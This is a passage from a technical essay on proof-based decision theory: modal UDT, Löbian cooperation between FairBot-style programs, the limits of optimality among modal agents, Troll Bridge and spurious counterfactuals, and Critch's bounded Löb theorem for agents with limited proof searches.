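A stronger predictor may remove the conflict. A comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers versions of the two universes that look for proofs in PA+100, and proposes that an agent can win in both by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. More generally, the comment conjectures that with N actions and one universe rewarding each action, some decision theory wins in all N universes if and only if the predictor uses PA+M with M at least N − 1.

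For modal decision theories as Fallenstein defined them, the level calculation contradicts this. "PA+M proves X" is true at levels 0 to M for every X, so at those levels both universes give the reward whatever the agent does. An agent's action at each level depends only on what the universe does at lower levels, so any modal decision theory takes the same action in both universes up to level M + 1. To win in both, it would have to take action 1 in universe 1 and action 2 in universe 2 at every level from M on, which it cannot do at level M, however large M is.

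The comment's argument counts how many different actions a decision theory could take at a given level. But a theory can only vary its action if the universes have already behaved differently at lower levels, and these two haven't. A program that reads the universe's source code could win in both by checking which text it was given and returning the matching action. PA can prove the result of this check, but no modal formula can express the check, because modal formulas can't distinguish provably equivalent programs.

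### Escalating modal UDT

Because PA cannot prove the oracle's "no" answers, the later searches of ordinary modal UDT cannot use them. Escalating modal UDT is a variant whose nth search uses PA+n, so each search can rely on the consistency of the theories that the earlier searches used.

This agent makes a fixed number of searches. Let m be larger than that number, so that PA+m is stronger than every theory the agent uses. It seems plausible that PA+m could always predict the agent. LaVictoire conjectured this for universes whose payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and of what PA+m proves about that action. His conjecture had two parts:

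- The predictor is correct. If the agent takes an action, PA+m proves that it does.
- The agent takes the action with the best payoff, given that the predictor is correct.

Jessica Taylor refuted both parts in *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*. Her first counterexample is this universe:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if PA+100 proves "A() == 2" else 0
    else:
        return 5
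```

The possible payoffs are 10, 5 and 0, and the agent asks about action 1 first for each of them.

| Level | First implication with a yes | Agent takes | "PA+100 proves A_2" | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | action 1 yields 10 | action 1 | true | 10 |
| 101 | action 1 yields 10 | action 1 | false | 0 |
| 102 | action 2 yields 10 | action 2 | false | 5 |
| 103 and above | action 2 yields 5 | action 2 | false | 5 |

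The agent takes action 2, which is the sensible choice, but PA+100 cannot prove that it does. PA+100 proves only what is true at every level from 100 on, and at levels 100 and 101 the agent still takes action 1. PA+102 could predict this agent. But if the universe used PA+102, the agent would switch to action 2 only at level 104, and the predictor would again be two steps too weak.

Taylor's second universe swaps the 10 and the 0, so that action 1 pays 10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2.

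| Level | First implication with a yes | Agent takes | "PA+100 proves A_2" | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | action 1 yields 10 | action 1 | true | 0 |
| 2 | action 2 yields 10 | action 2 | true | 5 |
| 3 | action 1 yields 5 | action 1 | true | 0 |
| 4 and above | action 2 yields 5 | action 2 | true | 5 |

This time the prediction is correct, but the agent gets 5, while a program that always takes action 1 gets 10. To learn that action 1 yields 10, the agent would have to prove that PA+100 does not prove A_2. That would imply that PA+100 is consistent, which the agent cannot prove in PA+1, the theory it uses for its first search.

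An agent that used PA+101 for all its searches would get 10 if it checked action 1 first, but still only 5 if it checked action 2 first. So a theory stronger than the predictor's isn't always enough, whereas on a fair problem every sufficiently strong theory in the series works.

Taylor suggested a different predictor that would use PA together with all true statements up to a certain logical complexity. The agent's action depends only on whether certain proofs exist. If a proof exists, PA can prove that it does. If the predictor's axioms also include every true statement of the form "no number encodes a proof of X", it can work out all the oracle's answers and therefore the action. No program could list these axioms, so this predictor is even more idealised than the agent.

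### Programs that read each other's code

In a game, the other player can also be a predictor. Barasz and colleagues study the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. The payoffs below are the same as before, ranging from 3 for defecting against a cooperator to 0 for cooperating with a defector.

The simplest way for two programs to cooperate safely is to compare their code. CliqueBot cooperates exactly if its opponent's code is identical to its own. In a game where each player submits a program, the programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) reports Moshe Tennenholtz's result that comparing code can sustain any achievable payoffs in which every player does better than they could guarantee alone. But two versions of CliqueBot defect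 against each other if their code differs even slightly.

Barasz and colleagues propose FairBot, which cooperates exactly if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each does so only if PA proves that the other does. Let p mean that the first cooperates and q that the second does, so that p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. If PA proves p ∧ q, it proves both p and q, so both programs cooperate. PA can verify this, so it proves □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q). By Löb's theorem it then proves p ∧ q, so both cooperate. This Löbian cooperation, which Slepnev first proved, doesn't require the programs to share any code. They can be written in different programming languages and can even use some theories that are incompatible with each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA plus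 "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that uses PA+1.

FairBot is an example of a modal agent. Write X(Z) for "X cooperates with Z". A modal agent X follows a rule of the form

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y_1), …, Z(Y_N))

for every opponent Z, where φ mentions these sentences only inside boxes and Y_1, …, Y_N are simpler modal agents. X can therefore base its action on what its opponent provably does against X, and also on what it provably does against other programs. FairBot uses only the statement about itself, so its rule is FB(Z) ↔ □Z(FB).

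*On notation for modal UDT* explains that a modal decision theory receives only the finished universe, with the agent already in it, and not the decision problem with the agent's slot still open. If it had the open problem, it could compute the outcome for the program that always takes action 1, the program that always takes action 2, and so on, then copy the most successful one. This method would be optimal on extensional problems, but it would treat the agent as something that can be swapped out of the universe. Fallenstein wanted to know how an agent should choose when it is just an ordinary part of the universe.

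### Modal UDT as a player

Soares and Fallenstein went through modal UDT's questions and found that it cooperates with an exact copy of itself. An agent whose first question is about cooperating cooperates at level 0, defects at level 1, and cooperates from level 2 on. PA can therefore prove that both players will do the same thing, but not that either will cooperate.

The copy can be written in another programming language, since the two programs still satisfy the same equations. It can also have a different default action, because neither agent ever reaches its default. But the result fails if the agents check the actions in different orders, for example if one checks cooperating first for each payoff and the other checks defecting first.

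| Level | Agent that asks about cooperating first | Agent that asks about defecting first | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | defects | 0 and 3 |
| 1 | defects | defects | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 3 and 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 and 2 |
| 4 and above | default | default | depends on the defaults |

By level 4, the players have gone through all four combinations of actions. Neither can prove a definite payoff for cooperating or for defecting, so both take their default actions. If the default is to defect, two agents that differ only in an arbitrary detail get 1 each instead of 2. Modal UDT ignores differences in wording that would stop two CliqueBots from cooperating, but its cooperation is more fragile than FairBot's.

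Playing against FairBot is the same problem for modal UDT as Newcomb's problem with an Omega that searches for proofs. Cooperating corresponds to taking one box, and FairBot's cooperation corresponds to the box being full, since FairBot's move and the box's contents both depend on □A_1. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 are in the same order as $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, so the earlier level tables apply. If modal UDT checks cooperation first, it takes its default action while FairBot defects. If it checks defection first, it cooperates and FairBot still defects, so modal UDT gets 0. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, gets 2 against FairBot.

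A theorem from Barasz and colleagues shows that the order of the questions does not cause the fault. Suppose a modal agent X considers only what its opponent does against X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, so FairBot's action against X is provably equivalent to CooperateBot's. Because provably equivalent formulas can be substituted for each other, X must act the same way against both, and so it cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

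Modal UDT defects against CooperateBot because PA proves that defecting yields 3. It therefore cannot provably cooperate with FairBot, whatever order it uses and whichever consistency axioms we add to its theory. To get FairBot's cooperation, it would have to give up the easy gain from defecting against CooperateBot.

PrudentBot avoids this by also checking how its opponent plays against DefectBot, the program that always defects. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot, which passes the second test, and defects against CooperateBot, which fails it. It also cooperates with itself. The second test needs PA+1 because FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot if PA were inconsistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. Modal UDT cannot use such a test, because its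 universe contains only the game it is playing.

### Why nobody found the best modal agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot, which suggests looking for an agent that does best of all. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles.

First, an opponent can reward an agent for how it acts towards a third agent. TrollBot cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. If PA is sound, an agent can get TrollBot's cooperation only by cooperating with DefectBot, which gives it a payoff of 0 in that game. More generally, if two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Any criterion of optimality must therefore allow the best agent to lose to some opponents.

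Restricting the competition to modal agents hides certain weaknesses. JustBot cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code therefore gets 3 against JustBot, by defecting while JustBot cooperates. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents cannot distinguish JustBot from FairBot.

The remaining obstacle is a modal agent's limited predictive power. WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that its opponent cooperates. At levels 0 to K it defects, like DefectBot. If a modal agent defects against DefectBot from some level on, and K is higher than that level, the agent also defects against WaitFairBot_K at level K, because the two opponents behave the same at all lower levels. PA+K then cannot prove that the agent cooperates, so there is no mutual cooperation. An agent that defects against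 DefectBot can still reach mutual cooperation with some WaitFairBots, but not with any whose K is high enough. As with LaVictoire's two universes, the agent has to choose its action before the two cases differ.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that, for any finite set of modal agents, some modal agent beats them all in this game. Every modal agent eventually settles on one action as the level increases. A winning opponent can therefore choose, at each level, the action that would have beaten its rival at the previous level, and stop adjusting once every rival in the set has settled.

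The game has no equilibrium even if the players choose their programs at random. There are only countably many modal agents, so a finite set of them carries nearly all the probability, and the other player can beat every agent in that set. Either player can therefore respond to the other's random choice with a chance of winning as close to 1 as they like. The game does have equilibria if the programs themselves can randomise their moves.

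Players can also use the levels to communicate. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that players who pick their programs independently can produce any joint probability distribution over their actions. One player randomly chooses a plan and encodes it in what its program would do at low levels, where some theory PA+n is inconsistent. The other programs recover the plan by searching for proofs and then follow it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players' total payoff is higher when one exploits the other than when both cooperate, they can use this method to decide by a fair coin flip who exploits whom. A version of this is an equilibrium, but only if the players use programs of unlimited complexity.

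In a later comment on Arbital's page about these games, LaVictoire wrote that the evidence pointed away from "any deeply useful form of optimality" for modal agents. He also found provability logic more restrictive than logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements, and had switched to them for most of his thinking about decision theory. He still considered games between modal agents useful for studying and illustrating a few basic concepts, but no longer an essential part of MIRI's research.

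## Whether provable implications are the right counterfactuals

Modal UDT interprets "action i would lead to outcome j" as "PA proves A_i → U_j". If PA proves this and the agent takes action i, the soundness of PA guarantees outcome j. Soundness doesn't guarantee the outcomes of actions the agent rejects, because the premises of those implications are false. A rejected action may therefore have led to a better outcome than the one PA proves it implies.

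### Models of arithmetic as possible worlds

PA proves exactly the sentences that are true in every model of PA, so it proves A_i → U_j if and only if outcome j occurs in every model in which the agent takes action i. In effect, the models of PA are the agent's possible worlds, and the agent accepts an answer about an action only if the same outcome occurs in every world where it takes that action.

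In the standard model, the agent takes its actual action, and it takes any other action only in non-standard models. The agent's code is the same in those models, but the oracle may answer yes about a sentence that has no real proof.

These models can be sorted by level. If PA+n is the weakest theory in the series that is inconsistent in a model, every variable-free modal formula has its level-n truth value there. In the five-and-ten problem with the $5 bill listed first, the agent takes the $5 only at level 0, so it evaluates the $5 only in models where PA is inconsistent. This does no harm, because the bill is worth $5 in those models too. But in any universe made of modal formulas, a rejected action occurs only in models where some PA+n is inconsistent, and in some universes the payoffs are different in those models.

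### Another agent or another action

An observer who judges the agent's choice also needs counterfactuals. The optimality theorem compares modal UDT with other agents in the same universe, not with what modal UDT itself would have got by acting differently. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein writes that the second comparison seems to be the one that matters. Fallenstein, Soares and Easwaran chose to compare agents because that looked easier to analyse.

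Comparing modal UDT with other agents can give a different verdict from comparing its actions by their provable implications. On the "evil" problem built against modal UDT, a simple rival agent does better. But PA proves both A_1 → U_2 and A_2 → U_2, so judged by provable implications, modal UDT would have gained nothing by acting differently.

To define what an agent would have got by acting differently, Fallenstein proposed that action i leads to outcome j if PA proves A_i → U_j and does not prove ¬A_i. In terms of models, the agent takes action i in at least one model, and outcome j occurs in all the models where it does. The definition gives no answer in two cases:

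- **Not enough counterfactuals.** PA refutes A_i, so the agent takes action i in no model at all.
- **Ambiguous counterfactuals.** The agent takes action i in some models, but they disagree about the outcome.

The program that always returns Low belongs to the first case. The proof search wrongly recommended Med to it, but this definition gives no answer about Med or High. That seems reasonable, since the program is just a constant. If we write its universe as a formula of ⊤ and ⊥, nothing in the formula shows which symbols stand for the program's choice.

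If every action leads to some outcome in this sense, Fallenstein calls the agent and its universe "fully informative". Modal UDT then takes an action that leads to the best of these outcomes. PA proves only one outcome for each action, so the search cannot stop before it reaches the best one, and it stops there.

Newcomb's problem with one-boxing listed first is not fully informative, because PA proves that the agent doesn't two-box, but the agent still gets the million. Fallenstein therefore also counts a case as "sufficiently informative" if PA proves A_i → U_1 for some action i, since the agent then gets the best outcome. Modal UDT is optimal in every sufficiently informative case.

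Only ambiguity can prevent this. If PA refutes an action, it also proves that the action implies outcome 1, which makes the case sufficiently informative. Two of modal UDT's earlier failures involve ambiguity: the reward that depends on Con(PA), when the agent checks action 1 first, and the Omega that searches for proofs, when the agent checks one-boxing first. In both, the observer can at least tell from the definition not to expect a good choice. Fallenstein called the optimality result "rather trivial", since the agent and the observer use the same implications, and also gave an example in which agent and observer both go wrong without warning.

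### An action that is bad only in the wrong models

In Fallenstein's example, action 2 always gives the middle outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it gives the worst:

- U_1: A_1 ∧ ¬□¬A_1
- U_2: A_2
- U_3: A_1 ∧ □¬A_1

Since PA is sound, it never proves that an agent avoids an action the agent takes. So any agent that takes action 1, including the program "return 1", gets the best outcome. Modal UDT nevertheless takes action 2. To prove this, let X be the sentence A_1 → □¬A_1, which means "if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't".

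1. Suppose PA proves X. Taking action 1 while PA proves ¬A_1 gives outcome 3, so PA also proves A_1 → U_3.
2. Now suppose the agent takes action 1. PA proves A_2 → U_2, so the search must have stopped there or earlier. The agent can only have chosen action 1 because PA proves A_1 → U_1 or A_1 → U_2.
3. PA then proves two different outcomes for action 1, so it proves ¬A_1.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves X.
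5. PA therefore does prove A_1 → U_3. If the agent took action 1, X would imply that PA proves it doesn't, and PA would be unsound. So the agent takes action 2.

A calculation by levels gives the same result. Here the agent asks about action 1 first:

| Level | First implication with a yes | Agent takes | □¬A_1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A_1 → U_1 | action 1 | true | worst |
| 1 | A_2 → U_1 | action 2 | false | middle |
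| 2 and above | A_2 → U_2 | action 2 | false | middle |

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the agent avoids action 1. Its reason for taking the action is the same as that of an agent that follows the chicken rule. The universe gives a bad outcome for exactly this way of choosing action 1, so the action looks bad in every model where the agent can examine it.

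This case is fully informative. PA proves one outcome for each action and refutes neither action, so by Fallenstein's definition the agent has chosen optimally.

The optimality theorem does not apply, because the problem is not provably extensional. All agents that take action 1 get the same outcome, but PA cannot prove this. At level 1, for example, "return 1" gets the best outcome, while an agent that takes action 1 if and only if PA is consistent gets the worst.

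Whether a stronger theory helps depends on the order in which the agent checks the actions. If an agent uses PA+1 and checks action 1 first, it takes action 1 at every level. It gets the worst outcome at level 0, but PA+1 excludes that level, and action 1 gives the best outcome from level 1 on, so the agent succeeds. However, it fails on a matching problem in which the punishment depends on what PA+1 proves. If the agent checks action 2 first, no theory PA+k solves even the original problem. The agent then takes action 2 at levels 0 to k and action 1 only at level k + 1. Since it does not take action 1 at any lower level, □¬A_1 is still true at level k + 1, and it gets the worst outcome.

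A comment under *Third-person counterfactuals* suggests a more generous definition, in which action i would lead to outcome j if PA + φ proves A_i → U_j without refuting A_i, for some true variable-free axiom φ. This doesn't help with the agent in the table. That agent takes action 1 only in models where PA is inconsistent, so any axiom that excludes those models also refutes A_1.

### What an impossible supposition should change

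Logic alone does not show which consequences of a false supposition are relevant. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the open conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. One can describe how the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP, and the description would still seem right if someone proved that P ≠ NP. Yet in ordinary logic a refuted statement implies everything, so no consequence would be more valid than any other. The same difficulty arises when one supposes that a deterministic program returns something other than its actual output. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic this supposition breaks and how that affects other programs, but are not certain that the question is meaningful.

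Modal UDT avoids the question only when PA cannot refute the agent's actions, and we can learn little from that case about programs in general. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent with options, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it qualifies.

In a game devised by Slepnev, better predictions lead to a worse result for the agent. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that UDT is a powerful predictor and writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1. The agent does so, because it can prove that 1 earns a dollar and any higher number earns nothing. These implications are correct for an opponent who writes 9. But the human chose 9 only because the agent would give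 way, and an agent that takes its opponent's choice as given when evaluating its options cannot resist this.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) says that when an agent imagines taking a different action, it should imagine changes in "all and only" the things that depend on the output of its decision procedure. The paper assumes that the agent can identify these things but does not say how. By this standard, modal UDT changes too much in Fallenstein's example. In the table above, the agent imagines action 1 only together with an inconsistency in PA, although the consistency of PA does not depend on what the agent does.

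### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a closely related problem and credits all its results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge guarded by a troll, for a payoff of 10, or take a worse route through the stream, for a payoff of 0. But if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

Suppose modal UDT asks about crossing first. Its reasoning is another application of Löb's theorem:

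1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. It must have crossed because PA also proves that crossing yields 10 or 0. These results conflict, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
3. PA then also proves, spuriously, that crossing yields 10. Since this is the agent's first question, PA can verify that the agent crosses.
4. PA has proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. It is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
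5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, not to its decision to stay off the bridge. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove its own logic consistent, so it cannot prove the bridge safe. He thinks the agent should be unsure whether the bridge would explode, but it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent.

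Demski compares this with the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, and crossing is evidence of it. The evidential agent and the proof-based agent both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed it.

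One reader objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code. The level calculation confirms this for modal UDT, which crosses safely and gets 10 if it checks not crossing before crossing. Demski replied that the troll can be adapted to the agent, since the general idea is to punish crossing "for a dumb reason". Fallenstein's example contains such a troll, which punishes the agent for taking action 1 when PA proves that the agent won't. Modal UDT avoids action 1 there, whichever action it checks first.

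### Whether the agent reasons correctly

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* defended the agent. One paraphrased it as arguing that, to cross, it would have to prove that crossing is a good idea and so prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Another said that the agent reasons correctly about the kind of agent it is, one that looks for logical certainty that isn't available, through no fault of its own.

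The implication is true and would be useful to a bystander. Anyone who knew the agent's code and saw the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. Another reader accepted this but held that the agent should not use the same counterfactual while deciding, and should consider what crossing causes while ignoring what it would reveal about the agent's logic.

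Demski illustrated the mistake with chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the next moves, so the sacrifice will fail. When questioned, Demski conceded that expecting further mistakes after a foolish move can make sense if there is an independent reason to think the move foolish. The reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because of the mistakes expected to follow it. He allowed that the proof-based agent might have an independent reason, because it can never know that crossing is safe and would not knowingly take a risk.

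Modal UDT would stay off the bridge even without its strange certainty about crossing. If PA proved nothing definite about crossing, not crossing would be the only option with a provable payoff. The lack of a provable payoff for crossing would not by itself keep an agent that can weigh risks off the bridge.

Demski therefore gives a version with probabilities. The agent assigns probability 0 to everything PA refutes. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, and if it assigns probability 0 to not crossing, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and doesn't cross if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

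Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from not crossing, so it crosses only if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. If it does cross, the troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent does not cross. The argument also works if the explosion yields only −0.000001, so caution cannot explain the refusal. The agent gives up a payoff of 10 because it is certain of a bad result that would not have happened.

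### Probabilities in place of proofs

The same obstacle arises for any probability distribution that respects PA's proofs. If PA proves A_1 → U_3 and the distribution gives A_1 a positive probability, then U_3 is certain given A_1. If the agent takes action 1 only in models where PA is inconsistent, conditioning on that action leaves only those models, however unlikely the agent considers them.

Logical inductors do not rule these models out. *Logical Induction* (2016) shows that if PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability a logical inductor over PA assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1. Yet its probability for "PA is consistent" approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because it never receives evidence against non-standard numbers.

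Experience does not reliably correct the error either. Demski reports that a logical-inductor agent that occasionally acts at random may cross the bridge for a long time and receive a reward of 10 each time, then discover the Löbian proof and stop. In this version, the troll also punishes random crossings. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, can keep crossing if it initially expects a high reward for crossing.

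These arguments all rely on some version of the chicken rule, such as random exploration, so dropping the rule would block them. But the agent would then be open again to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common.

Dai's original UDT used probabilities rather than proofs, and some recent work returns to it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write Dai's first version with conditional expectations. After an observation o, the agent takes the action a that maximises

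E_p(u | π*(o) = a)

Here u is the agent's utility, p is its probability distribution before any observation, and π* is its policy. The condition means "I take action a after observing o". If the agent doesn't yet know what it will do, the condition is neither a contradiction nor a tautology, so the expectation can be well defined even for an action the agent will reject.

The paper examines when such an agent would want to modify itself. If the agent chooses a whole policy at once, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. This requires only the fairness assumption that policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. If the agent chooses one response at a time, the result needs further assumptions, including that the agent expects its separate choices to fit together.

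These results take p as given, and logical induction does not yet provide a suitable p. Demski and colleagues name two problems. A logical inductor's early beliefs are close to arbitrary, so an agent should not commit itself to choices based on them. But if the agent waits until it has learned more mathematics, its choices may conflict with its earlier preferences. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that would rather switch to a different decision theory because of this conflict.

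The other problem is that such an agent's "observations" include the results of its own thinking, so a policy has to assign an action to each complete state of belief. A sentence describing such a state is far longer than any sentence the inductor has so far assigned a probability. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that handles these long sentences, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that UDT would be workable with it under some further conditions.

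*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the change of world explicit. When an agent considers an action to which its policy gives probability zero, it concludes that a different universe must govern the world. This resembles modal UDT's use of non-standard models, but the paper's framework specifies how agents and their environment may depend on one another. With suitable dependencies, mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is an equilibrium.

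None of this removes the difficulty in Troll Bridge as long as the agent treats its action as new information. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that almost any theory that treats actions this way fails on Troll Bridge. He also argues that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose.

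Demski proposes computing the counterfactual and conditional expectations separately while keeping them equal in practice. Suppose an agent has a counterfactual estimate of 10 for crossing and does not revise it in response to proofs. Even if PA proved that crossing yields −10, this agent would still cross because it expects 10, and the troll does not punish crossing for that reason. The Löbian argument therefore fails, and the conditional expectation can also remain at 10. Demski chose the estimate of 10 by hand and had not yet found a general rule for producing such estimates.

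## Agents with limited proof searches

Modal UDT needs an oracle because it must determine whether a proof of any length exists. An agent that could run on a real computer would have to search only proofs up to some fixed length, as Slepnev's 2010 program did, and treat a failed search as meaning that no proof exists. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives code for such a search, which lists every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether any of them is a valid proof of the statement. The search always finishes, but it can take impractically long, because even a two-symbol alphabet has more strings of length 300 than there are atoms in the observable universe.

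A limited search can fail to prove even easy statements. One program that Critch and colleagues describe cooperates unless it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will defect. Against DefectBot, it cooperates if k is 10, because no proof fits into ten characters. If k is a billion, or about 200,000 pages of text, it finds the proof and defects.

### What changes without the oracle

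As with Slepnev's program, PA can now prove what the agent does, so there are spurious proofs about every action the agent doesn't take. A proof that traces the agent's whole search is too long for the agent to find, but a shorter one might exist.

Modal UDT deals with this without any extra rule because it considers the best outcome first. If the agent runs its usual proof searches but only finds proofs of up to N symbols, a weaker form of the earlier guarantee still holds. Whenever PA proves within N symbols that some action leads to outcome j, the agent gets outcome j or a better one. If the universe also halts, the guarantee requires only that PA is consistent, for the same reason as with Slepnev's program.

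The limit therefore has to be large enough to include the informative proofs. These are short in the five-and-ten problem, so the agent takes the $10 even with a modest limit. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma for the same reason. But if the universe performs a long computation before paying the $10, the informative proof may exceed the limit, in which case the agent takes the $5 because it missed a proof, not because it acted on a spurious one. If a proof that the agent leaves the $10 were a few symbols shorter than N, the agent would also find a proof that taking the $10 yields $10, and would take it.

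The limit also restricts what the agent can prove about its own action. Suppose it considers the $5 bill first. A proof slightly shorter than N that it takes the $10 would give a proof that taking the $5 yields $10, and the agent would then take the $5. So any proof that it takes the $10 must be at least about N symbols long. For the agent with the oracle, the same statement was equivalent to Con(PA), which PA could not prove.

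### Taking any action that has a short refutation

A fixed N is another of the magic constants that Slepnev wanted to avoid. The 2023 LessWrong post *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* describes an agent whose search has no fixed limit. For each action in turn, the agent searches all proofs of length 0, 1, 2 and so on. When it finds a proof of the action's payoff, it finishes searching proofs of that length and moves on to the next action. If it finds a proof that it will not take the action, it takes the action at once. If it finds neither proof, the search never ends, so the method requires PA to prove a payoff for every action.

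Let n be the length of the shortest proof of a payoff for some action. If PA is consistent, it has no refutation of that action with n symbols or fewer. If it had one, the agent would find it and take the action, and PA could trace the run and prove that the agent took the action, contradicting the refutation. Slepnev's oracle agent needed a sound theory for this step, but consistency is enough here because every run is finite. The payoff proof that the agent uses therefore doesn't contain a refutation of the action, so the payoff can't follow merely from the rule that a false premise implies everything.

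A proof might still reach a wrong payoff in some other way, and if it were shorter than the informative proof, the agent would stop there. The post suggests that the agent could keep looking for refutations a little longer, for example up to n + 100. A proof of a wrong payoff and a proof of the right one together refute the action, because the universe returns only one payoff. So the search for refutations has to cover the combined length of the two proofs, plus a few lines. The agent doesn't know that length when it finds the first proof, and 100 extra symbols would not be enough in a universe with a long computation.

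Nesov pointed out in the comments that this was the chicken rule. He added that the result from provability logic also holds without an oracle, by a variant of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

Comparing proof lengths does not always identify the right counterfactuals, however. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where an implication should not be trusted even though it has a short proof and its premise has no short refutation. In its example, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent. PA proves that taking action 1 yields 0, and it has no proof of any length that the agent won't take action 1. Intuitively, though, the action would have yielded 10.

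### Löb's theorem for short proofs

Both the spurious proofs and the cooperation between FairBots depend on Löb's theorem. Andrew Critch wondered whether these results also depended on unlimited searches, and complained that the agents in the paper by Barasz and colleagues were "not actually algorithms". His blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* explains why the ordinary theorem doesn't settle the question. A FairBot that searches proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols can show that it would cooperate with its copy if a proof of this existed within that limit. To apply Löb's theorem, it would have to show that it would cooperate if a proof of any length existed.

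Critch then proved a version of the theorem for limited searches. It appeared in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) and in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Let □_k X mean "X has a proof of at most k symbols", and let φ[k] be a statement about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". In its simplest form, the theorem is:

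- **If** the proof system proves, for all k above some number k₁, that □_k φ[k] → φ[k],
- **then** there is a number k₂ such that φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above k₂.

FairBots with limit k meet the condition because each finds any proof of cooperation that has at most k symbols, and then cooperates. So they cooperate if k is large enough. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that infinite computing resources do not cause the strange behaviour of such agents.

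His theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k with about log k symbols, as ordinary digits do.
- It allows abbreviations.
- If a statement has a proof of ℓ symbols, the system can prove that this proof exists, using a number of symbols at most proportional to ℓ.

The argument resembles the proof of Löb's theorem given earlier, but also tracks proof lengths. Let g be a limit that grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k, such as (log k)². Let B[k] be a sentence provably equivalent to □_g B[k] → φ[k].

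1. Suppose B[k] has a proof of at most g symbols. By the last assumption, the system can prove □_g B[k] at moderate cost. Together with B[k], this gives a proof of φ[k].
2. If k is large, this proof is shorter than k symbols, because g is tiny compared with k. So □_k φ[k] is true, and by the theorem's condition φ[k] is true as well.
3. The system can carry out steps 1 and 2 for all large k at once, which amounts to a single proof that B[k] holds for all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols.
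4. So B[k] really does have a proof of at most g symbols. By step 1, φ[k] then has a proof of fewer than k symbols.

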